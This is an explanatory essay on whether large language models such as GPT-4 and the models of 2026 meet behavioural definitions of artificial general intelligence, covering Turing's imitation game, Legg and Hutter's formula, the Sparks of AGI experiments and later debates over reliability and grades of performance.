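# Do large language models already meet a behavioural definition of artificial general intelligence?

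## What it means to define general intelligence by behaviour

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks count, which humans set the standard and how well the machine has to do. For a long time this vagueness mattered little, because no machine was a plausible candidate. It became important in 2023, when some researchers began to argue that such a machine already existed.

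A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers (its weights) a computer tunes on examples. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a unit of text roughly the size of a word, and then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. GPT-4, which the company OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, went through both stages, with human ratings guiding the second. It accepted images as well as text, and OpenAI did not disclose its size. GPT-4 became a candidate for generality because one set of weights could draft an essay, find a bug in a program and answer questions from a medical licensing exam. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, in 2025, and GPT-5 succeeded it. A verdict on GPT-4 need not hold for the models of late 2026, so they should be judged separately.

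The term is much older than large language models. Mark Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about technologies that might upend military planning. He meant systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. The phrase spread from a separate coinage. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI around 2002 and could not settle on a title, as "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book was published under that name in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He admits that "general" is an awkward word, because every real system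 will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

Gubrud's wording requires a system to be able to replace a person in a factory, which concerns its behaviour, and to be as complex as a brain, which concerns its internal structure. A behavioural definition keeps only the requirements on behaviour.

### Turing's substitute for a definition

The best-known proposal for judging machines by behaviour came almost half a century before the term "artificial general intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) started from the question "Can machines think?" but declined to answer it in that form. He remarked that if common usage fixes the meaning of "think", the question should be answered by an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator exchanges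 typed messages with them to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, Turing has a man play opposite the machine. This version is closer to what people now call a Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human.

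Because the messages are typed, the test separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing in a beauty competition, just as he would not penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator may ask about almost anything, and Turing's sample questions cover a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem.

Turing did not define thinking, and he called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. People often treat this forecast as a pass mark. Turing also accepted that a machine might fail the game and still do something that deserves the name of thinking, but is very different from what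 a man does. He called this objection a very strong one, but replied that it need not trouble anybody if some machine does play the game well. He also allowed that there is a mystery about consciousness.

### Behaviour as definition and behaviour as evidence

Turing's account of the game allows two readings of a machine's success. On one, the game replaces the question of whether machines can think, so once a machine plays well there is nothing further to ask. On the other, the machine's answers are evidence of something else, such as whether it understands. Turing suggests this second reading when he compares the game to an oral examination, in which the examiner asks follow-up questions about a poem to find out whether the candidate understands it or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

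A body temperature above about 38 °C is, near enough, what a fever is, but it is only evidence of an infection. If tests find no infection, the patient still has a fever. Similarly, if intelligence is defined by behaviour, a system that performs well enough is intelligent whatever is discovered about its insides. If behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, good performance is a reason, perhaps a strong one, to think the system is intelligent, but a discovery about its insides could overturn that conclusion.

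The two attitudes lead to different conclusions about an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It converses flawlessly by using a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with a ready-made output. If behaviour is evidence of intelligence, discovering the table removes the reason to think the machine is intelligent, because the table accounts for its good answers. Legg and Hutter (2007) take the other side in *Universal Intelligence*. They call their approach "unabashedly functional" and say that they do not care whether a system succeeds through a clever algorithm or an enormous table, so long as it succeeds across a huge range of problems.

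Even under a behavioural definition, intelligence has to be inferred from a sample of behaviour, because nobody can observe everything a system would do. A sample is usually enough for people because of what examiners already know about people. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not a bundle of special-purpose routines for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for a human, or even an ape, but it may be false for a computer, which could earn a respectable score and be next to useless at anything else. They draw a parallel with randomness, where a sequence of digits can pass every statistical test anyone has tried on it and still follow a hidden pattern.

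People on both sides of the AGI dispute tend to confuse two inferences. The first is from the behaviour that testers have seen to the behaviour that they have not. The second is from behaviour as a whole to understanding, reasoning, or whatever else might lie behind it. A person who defines intelligence behaviourally needs only the first. Whether a model meets the definition is still open to dispute, because a model that does very well on published tests and badly elsewhere would fail it.

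### Four choices that every behavioural definition has to make

A behavioural definition of general intelligence has to specify the tasks, the group of humans used for comparison, the level the machine must reach relative to that group, and the testing conditions. If it leaves any of these open, two careful people can reach opposite verdicts from the same results.

Changing only the comparison group can change how intelligent a test-taker appears. On the original formula for the intelligence quotient, a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Compared with twelve-year-olds, the same child would be average. Test conditions matter as much, such as how long the test lasts, what tools are available and whether the test-taker may practise. For a language model, they include the harness, which is the software that manages the model's context, memory and actions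 during a test.

Turing's imitation game specifies most of what a behavioural definition needs. The tasks are whatever an interrogator can raise in typed conversation. The machine is compared with the man whose place it takes, and it meets the standard if the interrogator errs as often with it as with him. The testing conditions are less settled, because the five-minute limit and the "average interrogator" come from Turing's forecast rather than the rules of the game, and a patient expert might well get a different result.

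A common definition of AGI is a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. "Almost all" presupposes a way of counting tasks, but tasks have no natural units. Translating from French might be one task, or one for each kind of document. "A human" is also ambiguous. No single person can draft a contract, prove a theorem in topology and interpret a chest X-ray, so a machine that matched one well-educated adult at every task would fall far short of one that matched the people who work in each field. The definition also leaves out the level of performance, since "can do" might mean once in ten attempts or every time. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers tried to specify that level with a series of grades running up to "Superhuman". According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, they deliberately graded demonstrations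 of what a system can do and set aside how it does it.

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The comparison is presumably with the people who do the work now, and the standard is higher than in the common formulation because the system has to outperform them. "Highly autonomous" is a demanding condition of testing because it rules out success that depends on a person checking every step. The set of tasks is the problem. Much valuable work is physical, and the definition doesn't exclude it, so a system that only reads and writes might fail because it can't do physical work. "Most" could refer to the number of occupations, the hours worked or the wages paid. The set of tasks also changes, since work that machines make cheap may stop being valuable, so a system could in principle make the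 standard harder to meet as it got closer to meeting it.

A system can meet one of these definitions and not the other. Suppose a program answers any typed question as well as a competent professional but loses track of a project after a day without supervision. It would meet the common formulation, read generously, but not OpenAI's standard.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

The most exact behavioural definition comes from the same Shane Legg who suggested the name AGI, working with Marcus Hutter. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned the sentence into a formula:

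Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols stand for the following.

- π (pi) is the agent, the system under assessment. Mathematically it is nothing more than a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and yields the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ (mu) is an environment: a game, a puzzle, a job. It is a rule too, and it produces what the agent observes next and how much reward the agent receives.
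- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total can never exceed 1.
- E is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity in this sense, because a very short program can print it; a long random string has high complexity.
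- Υ (upsilon) is the result, which they call the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment, and each additional bit of complexity halves it. The weights have to be unequal because equal positive weights over infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, a sensible person would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that fits those four numbers equally well continues with 58. They think an agent that expects simple patterns should do better on average, and the weighting gives such an agent a higher score.

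A simplified example has two environments and invented numbers; the real programs for these environments would be much longer. The first environment is a game that rewards the player for never making the same move twice in a row, with a complexity of 3 bits and so a weight of 1/8. The second is chess, with a complexity of 10 bits and a weight of 1/1,024. A chess computer that can do nothing else gets 0 in the simple game and 1 at chess, so its score is 1/8 × 0 + 1/1,024 × 1, or about 0.001. A modest learning program picks up the simple game after a few mistakes and gets 0.8, but gets 0 at chess. Its score is 1/8 × 0.8 + 1/1,024 × 0 = 0.1, about a hundred times higher. Mastering chess as well would raise its score by only about 1 per cent.

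Legg and Hutter want this ranking. They say that Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, has very low universal intelligence, lower than a simple program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. But the ranking depends on the weights. If the two toy environments each had a weight of one half, the chess computer would score 0.5 and the learner 0.4. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper on decisions with missing data, supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection is compatible with defining intelligence by behaviour, but it removes the reason for preferring these particular weights to others. Legg and Hutter concede a related weakness. The length of the shortest program depends somewhat on which computer runs it, so changing the computer can change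 the order in which agents rank, and they know of no elegant solution.

Of the four choices, the formula specifies the tasks exactly. The conditions are fairly definite too, since the agent learns what is wanted only from rewards and its computing time doesn't affect its score. The formula has no comparison group because Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale that could include a fly, a person and a program. It also sets no required level, so using Υ to decide whether a system is AGI would require adding a threshold. The obvious candidate is a typical human's score, but that is unknown. Legg and Hutter even wonder whether it might be unimpressive, given how specialised the brain is for processing what human senses deliver.

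The measure also cannot be calculated, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program and K can only be approximated. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test "not straightforward" to build. Legg and Hutter do not consider this a defect, because they think a definition should capture the concept and that tests can come later. That is a fair defence of the formula as theory, but anyone who wants to know whether GPT-4 or a model of late 2026 is an AGI still has to use the looser definitions and make the choices they leave open.

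### The four positions

Some researchers hold that language models from GPT-4 onward are already artificial general intelligence, because intelligence should be judged by what a system does and these models do enough. Others agree that behaviour is the right standard but think the models still fall short of it. A third group argues that behaviour alone cannot show intelligence, however good it becomes, because it does not establish what produces it. Still others think the question has no definite answer, because "AGI" has no definite threshold.

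## The case that current language models already qualify

The argument that language models are already generally intelligent developed over about three years, and the evidence offered for it changed. In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft claimed to have seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, based on its surprising answers to odd questions. That October, two computer scientists wrote that AGI had already arrived, citing the breadth of what models could attempt. In February 2026, four academics defended much the same conclusion in *Nature*, relying partly on expert-level results, many of which came after GPT-4.

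### Early experiments with GPT-4

Some Microsoft researchers got access to GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022, about six months before its release. Microsoft had invested more than a billion dollars in OpenAI, so it had a stake in the outcome, though several of the researchers began as sceptics. Fourteen of them, including the computer scientist Sébastien Bubeck, wrote up their findings in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They tested a text-only version that was still in development, while the released model also accepted images.

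Bubeck explained on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast (2023) why the group did not rely on standard tests. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, which might have included the questions. Google had hidden a code in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, to guard against this, and GPT-4 had learned the code. Tests written for people have a different fault because they leave out abilities that people are assumed to have. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers, and on the Amazon interview it outscored every human user of the practice site, but these interviews don't test whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow.

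The group therefore invented tasks that were unlikely to appear online. Several members described three of them in *Greetings, People Of Earth*, an episode of the radio programme This American Life. In one, Bubeck asked how to arrange a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. An earlier version of ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested starting with the book, laying the eggs on it in a three-by-three square to spread the weight, and then adding the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, point upwards on the bottle cap.

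Bubeck also asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for making diagrams in mathematical papers. The result was crude, an oval on four rectangles, but it had hooves, a mane and a horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that the model had memorised an existing unicorn. The researchers then deleted the code for the horn and turned the animal to face the other way. When they gave the altered code to a fresh session of GPT-4 and asked it to add the horn, it put the horn on the head.

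The last of the three was a puzzle about beliefs. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. GPT-4 correctly said where each man would think the cat was when they came back, and added that the box and the basket think nothing because they are not sentient. This is weaker evidence than the unicorn because the puzzle is famous, and the training data probably contained many versions of it with solutions.

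The unicorn test is the best of these experiments because the researchers changed the task in a way that should have caused a model that had only memorised a drawing to fail. But one good answer is weak evidence of how often a model will give good answers, and outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version of the model. Several researchers who had read the paper told This American Life that proving intelligence would take many experiments that nobody had yet done.

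Bubeck openly described GPT-4's failures. His favourite example gives a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and asks which single digit to change so that the total changes by a given amount. Changing the 7 to an 8, for instance, adds 3, so the natural method is to try the digits in turn before answering. GPT-4 instead named a digit more or less at random and then, once the mistake was part of the text it was continuing, justified it. It also made errors in simple addition, played tic-tac-toe terribly and confidently gave the wrong gate for a McDonald's at Seattle airport.

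These failures partly explain the word "sparks". To Bubeck, GPT-4 had general intelligence in the sense that it could take up any topic, reason about it and use tools. He accepted his interviewer's term "lowercase" AGI for this because the model lacked memory and learning, which he considered fundamental. Every session started from nothing, and users could not easily teach the model new concepts. His co-author Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, was still unwilling to say that the model truly understood. Another co-author, the mathematician Ronen Eldan, called it an intellectual being by his standards, but then said that perhaps he did not want to call it intelligent, only capable of what an intelligent person can accomplish. Later defenders developed this second, purely behavioural claim.

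### Breadth as the decisive property

In October 2023, the magazine *Noema* published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. They made the claim without the earlier hedging. They admitted that the models of 2023 invented citations, repeated biases from their training data and got simple sums wrong, but said that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

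They compared these models to ENIAC, an electronic computer of 1945. ENIAC could carry out instructions in sequence, repeat them, and choose between them depending on a condition. Earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer lacked this flexibility, which is why people now recognise ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to look back on ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude, the best-known models of 2023, in the same way. They find five kinds of generality in them:

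- Topics: the training text covers anything that people have written about online.
- Tasks: one model can summarise, translate, explain, write stories, answer questions and call on other software to take actions.
- Modalities: many models handle images as well as text, and some handle sound, video or the sensors and motors of a robot.
- Languages: large models converse in dozens of languages and can translate between pairs for which they saw no example translations.
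- Instructability: a model can pick up a new task from its prompt, with no further training.

Instructability, which researchers call in-context learning, matters most to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument. A user can show the model a few worked examples or just describe the task. In one of their illustrations, the user defines "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some; "give" and "take" would qualify. Deep Blue could only play chess, and MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, dealt only with bacterial infections. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider even a system trained on many tasks narrow if its engineers chose each task beforehand. With in-context learning, a model can attempt any task a user can describe, including ones its designers never imagined.

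The ENIAC comparison is only approximate. Given enough time and storage, a general-purpose computer gets the right result for any calculation that someone can program, so a weak machine is mainly slower. A language model that is weak at a task gives a wrong answer, and more time doesn't guarantee a right one. So even if the models of 2023 could attempt almost anything, how well they did it is a separate question. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that the models perform "competently" on nearly any information task that people can do, provided that the task can be set and answered in words and performance on it can be measured. They don't name a comparison group, and many tasks that people do at work, such as calming an angry client, are hard to score. They also describe general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions, on which progress is continuous. The only sharp break they defend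 is between systems that need training for each task and systems that don't.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's most useful contribution may be their distinction between two kinds of criticism. A prescriptive critic says that a system must both pass the test and work in a certain way, for instance by manipulating explicit symbols according to rules. An empirical critic says that a system without such symbols will not pass. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism because they think a good test should be sufficient by itself, and that people should improve a test that isn't. They take empirical criticism seriously until a system passes, which refutes it. Much of their disagreement with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom they quote as a leading critic, is about which kind of criticism he is making.

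This is a good way to sort objections for anyone who already defines intelligence by behaviour, but it gives other people no reason to adopt such a definition, since they deny that a test should be enough. It also makes the conclusion depend on good tests. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point to many tests with novel questions that a model cannot answer from memory, but they concede that some measures deserve scepticism and that better tests are needed. For example, developers often tuned models narrowly to the kinds of question in law and medical exams, so a pass did not make a model a qualified lawyer or doctor. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also warn that people tend to assume intelligence behind any fluent reply. They call this the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the hero of *Being There*, whom others take seriously because he looks like someone they should take seriously.

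### The argument from individual humans

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist wrote it as an invited Comment for *Nature*, so it is an opinion piece rather than a peer-reviewed paper. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do. They then require sufficient breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and sufficient depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They use clear cases to judge what is sufficient, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

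Their argument can be set out as five premises.

1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. A standard that would exclude individual humans is too strict.
3. General intelligence therefore does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like mind or superintelligence.
4. Evidence of general intelligence comes in three tiers of increasing difficulty, and current models reach the first two, which is more than people demand of one another.
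5. The best explanation of this evidence is that the models have general intelligence.

Few people will dispute the first premise, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge a coherent view on which nobody has general intelligence, and set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran questioned this in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Turing defined exactly what makes a computing machine universal, namely that it can do whatever any other such machine can do, but Easwaran saw no clear sign that Turing would have applied the notion to intelligence. If Easwaran is right, "general" in the Comment may mean little more than "about as broad as a person". Chen could accept that, because he concludes only that insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current models do too. In *Turing cycles*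 (2026), the philosopher P. D. Magnus makes a separate complaint, that the Comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The slip matters because the second term has acquired extra requirements. A reader could accept everything Chen and colleagues say about general intelligence and still deny that the models are AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform humans at most valuable work.

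The second premise is sound, but it only rules out tests that ordinary people fail, such as revolutionising physics. Failing a test that nearly every adult passes, such as recalling last week's conversation or getting better at a job over several months, could still disqualify a model. Bubeck's two reservations about GPT-4, on memory and learning, were of this type.

One commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thought the bar too low for another reason. A model has far more data, memory and energy than any person, so perhaps it should be compared with a human who had the same resources. The commenter likened the Comment's approach to firing a projectile from a cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that flight has been achieved. This objection is reasonable if intelligence means doing much with little, but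 it doesn't count against a behavioural definition, which concerns what a system can do, regardless of the resources it uses.

The third premise lists what general intelligence does not require. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, summarises the reasons: few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism, no individual can do every cognitive task, and the human brain is only one way to build a mind. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, replies that this is no help without a rule for how far a system may depart from the human pattern, since someone could otherwise defend the intelligence of a stone by saying that it need not think as we do. The example is weak because the Comment does have a rule, which requires breadth and depth, and a stone shows neither. Feser's stronger objection is that the definition is circular if a "cognitive"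 task is one that requires intelligence. Chen and colleagues can avoid this by listing the domains they mean, as they partly do, but then they have to defend the list.

The fourth premise introduces the evidence, which Chen and colleagues sort into three tiers. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which they associate with the Turing test. In one such test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second tier is expert performance, including gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which Chen and colleagues do not require because few humans achieve it.

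The order of the tiers reflects which abilities usually occur together in people. A person who wins a medal in mathematics can almost certainly also keep an appointment and learn from last week's mistake, so nobody needs to test for those abilities separately. Inferring the easy ability from the hard one is unsafe with a model, for the reason Bubeck gave about job interviews. Yet no tier covers the ordinary things that most adults can do and examiners never ask about. The Comment is right that models offer stronger evidence than people do for the feats it lists, but it leaves out what examiners already know about people.

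The strength of the fifth premise depends on what "general intelligence" means. If it means something behind the behaviour, such as understanding, critics reply that a lookup table or a clever mimic could behave equally well. A strict behaviourist can ignore that objection and treat the premise as a prediction that a model which does well across so many tests will also do well at tasks nobody has tested. The competing explanation, roughly the one Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, is that the model does well because developers trained it on huge numbers of problems similar to those in the tests. Bergen himself says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, which makes it harder to be confident about which explanation is best. Results on new problems should count for more than another high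 score on a familiar kind of exam.

### Replies on agency, embodiment, learning and error

Chen and colleagues answer many objections briefly, and commenters on the Daily Nous post thought several of the answers were too quick.

One objection is that language models lack agency. Chen and colleagues concede that models do not set independent goals, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. They reply that intelligence does not require autonomy, and compare a model to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when asked. Will Conner, who stressed that he was no expert, found this reply insufficient. He wrote that it is at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when it meets a new situation and adapt as it pursues them. Chen and colleagues also say that people should not confuse autonomy with intelligence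 and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, but neither remark shows that a system can be generally intelligent without autonomy.

A commenter on Leiter Reports argued that agency might matter because nobody specifies the task in an open-ended situation, so a competent system has to work out what is worth doing. In behavioural terms, a new manager whose only instruction is to improve a failing department must decide which problems to tackle, which is surely one of the cognitive tasks that humans do. The Oracle could answer questions about the department, but someone else would have to think of them. Another commenter replied that models' lack of independent goals is probably a product choice, since companies want predictable models, and that models already set themselves subgoals when they work through a problem. If so, the deficit is not permanent. But the Comment is about what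 models can do now, so its claim still depends on whether "almost all" tasks includes open-ended work.

In their Comment, Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not require a body. They say people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They also point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They suggest that demanding a body reflects an "anthropocentric bias". Conner objected that people usually demand a body because general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its surroundings and adjust to it, a reason that has nothing to do with human bodies. He added that Hawking is a poor stand-in for a brain in a vat, because he was an embodied person who acted on his own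 initiative, with technological help. He also noted that the alien and the brain may seem intelligent without having *general* intelligence.

Daniel Story found a more damaging problem. The Comment defines general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body. When critics point this out, Chen and colleagues accuse them of measuring machines by a human standard, but the Comment's own definition does the same. Story concludes that the alien might be intelligent and still fail that definition.

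Chen and colleagues could repair this in two ways. They could say that "almost all" leaves room to drop motor tasks, but then they need to say how much else it lets them drop. Or they could define cognitive tasks to exclude movement, as Turing did when he had the interrogator communicate by typing. The second repair is simpler, and many people would accept it. It limits the conclusion to tasks that one can do through a screen, which is still a substantial claim but a smaller one than the Comment's title suggests.

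One objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi answers that infants and language models differ too much for this comparison. She thinks the simplest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern, while the model relies on sheer quantity of data. Bubeck would dispute her starting point because he thinks training is closer to evolution than to one person's learning, so a fair comparison would include the long evolutionary history that shaped the infant's brain.

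The chess example shows that learning a skill slowly need not make the skill worse, but this doesn't apply to tasks where the skill is learning quickly. Someone who joins a card game at a party, or takes over a colleague's files on Monday, has to learn from a few examples and often has to remember what they learn. In-context learning covers part of this, since a model can pick up the rules of a game from a prompt. However, the model's weights stay the same, so unless notes are saved outside the model, it has to learn the rules again in the next session.

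The last of the four objections is hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. The Comment answers that hallucination is becoming less common, and that people too have false memories and confidently assert things that are wrong. Freschi called this an equivocation on the word "hallucination", because a model that errs has merely picked the wrong statistical association, and its mistakes can be quite unlike human ones. A behaviourist need not care about the mechanism, but the unusual pattern of mistakes matters because it affects how far anyone can rely on the system. Another commenter argued that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own answers are likely to be shaky, and would probably be right, whereas a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. That overstates the case, but knowing what one doesn't know is a cognitive ability, and human fallibility doesn't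 show that a model has it.

Each reply points to someone who lacks the ability in question but is plainly intelligent. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, extended the method to memory. He compared the models' failure to recall earlier conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and did not think that such deficits rule out general intelligence. These comparisons are persuasive individually, but they don't show that a mind can do without all of these abilities at once. Hawking had an excellent memory, and a patient with Korsakoff's can walk into the kitchen and decide to make tea. The Comment gives no example of a human who lacks all of the abilities.

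### Whether the argument covers GPT-4

Chen and colleagues write about the frontier models of early 2026. Some of their supporters think earlier models also qualify. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini commented on Leiter Reports that the Comment's conclusion had been true for more than two years, which would include GPT-4, though he gave no argument. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig certainly meant to include GPT-4, along with weaker models from 2023.

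The Comment's evidence does not fully support that conclusion. GPT-4 could write, converse and discuss almost any subject, so it has a good claim to the first tier, but its claim to the second is weaker. Bubeck credited GPT-4 with solving some olympiad-level problems, but a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad came only in 2025, from later systems such as a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini. By then, developers had begun training models on many problems with checkable answers, and the models had learned to write out long chains of steps, try different approaches and go back over mistakes. GPT-4 lacked that training, so its failure on Bubeck's digit puzzle is unsurprising. The Comment also requires strong performance within each domain, which is hard to reconcile with errors in simple addition.

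A defender of GPT-4 could answer that the second tier isn't required. Chen and colleagues say that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, and if literacy and good conversation are enough for a person, they should be enough for GPT-4. This argument is consistent, but it relies entirely on conversation, where Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn that fluency is most likely to mislead. The argument is much better supported for the models of 2026.

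## The case that the models are still short of the behavioural standard

Many people who reject these claims agree that behaviour should settle whether a machine is intelligent, but think language models do not yet behave well enough. They can point to failures by GPT-4 that would count against it under almost any definition. Their case against the models of late 2026 relies more on particular gaps, so it depends more on how a definition treats a system that is excellent at some things and poor at others.

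### Generality without reliability

The week after *Noema* published Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). They accepted that models trained to predict text could do many language tasks fairly well. Their main complaint was that the results were unreliable. The models of 2023 could not count, multiply five-digit numbers or consistently follow the rules of chess, although their training text presumably explained all three. The models also invented facts when writing biographies.

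Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that the models performed "competently" on nearly any information task that people can do in words. Marcus and Davis answered with tasks that fit that description, such as checking whether a claim is true, reading a full-length book and cross-examining a hostile witness. Another of their examples, driving a car, is weaker because a defender can exclude it as partly physical. Marcus and Davis were also unimpressed by exam results, because outsiders did not know how many law exams GPT-4 had seen in training.

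Reliability is part of behaviour, and errors compound over a long task. If a system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, the figure is 90 per cent. Two systems that look almost equally good on single questions can therefore differ greatly in the work they can do alone.

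Another of the article's arguments is weak. Marcus and Davis say that if language models were AGI, people would presumably use them for everything, whereas engineers in robotics, planning and game playing mostly used other methods. But people have general intelligence and still use calculators, because a specialised tool is often more efficient and more accurate.

They also complained that the essay lowered the standard for AGI. Marcus had drawn up criteria for AGI in 2022, for a proposed bet with Elon Musk, after consulting Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg. By Marcus and Davis's account, Legg agreed that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had set a lower standard. Marcus repeated the complaint in 2026, when he and two colleagues replied to the *Nature* Comment. In that reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence, including in unfamiliar situations,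 and that Chen and colleagues weakened the term. Their history is partly right, but one of the definitions they cite, Legg and Hutter's, sets no pass mark, so it cannot show that a model has failed.

### Grades of performance

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the yes-or-no question with a grid. One side of the grid records how well a system performs, and the other records whether it is narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the grid, which has six levels of performance:

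- Level 0, No AI.
- Level 1, Emerging: somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which means as good as the middle one.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than every human.

Morris and colleagues' scheme classes Deep Blue and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". It classed ChatGPT and Google's Bard as only "Emerging AGI", because their abilities were broad but inconsistent. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the scheme put the systems of around 2024 no higher than "Emerging AGI", and no general system had reached Level 2.

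A system's rating in this scheme depends heavily on the comparison with "skilled adults". *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) leaves out those words when it summarises the scheme, and describes the thresholds as the share of people whom a system outperforms. The two versions can give very different results. Someone who has studied Japanese for a year reads it better than most of humanity, because most people cannot read it at all, but is near the bottom among people who have learnt to read it.

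Both sides can cite ChatGPT's rating of "Emerging AGI". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could say that this is a kind of AGI, and Marcus could say that it is the lowest kind, below the level of a competent adult. The grid doesn't specify which level counts as AGI without a qualifier. It also requires a general system to reach its level on only *most* cognitive tasks. If "most" means just over half, a system could be "Competent" and still be very bad at a large minority of those tasks.

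### A score out of 100

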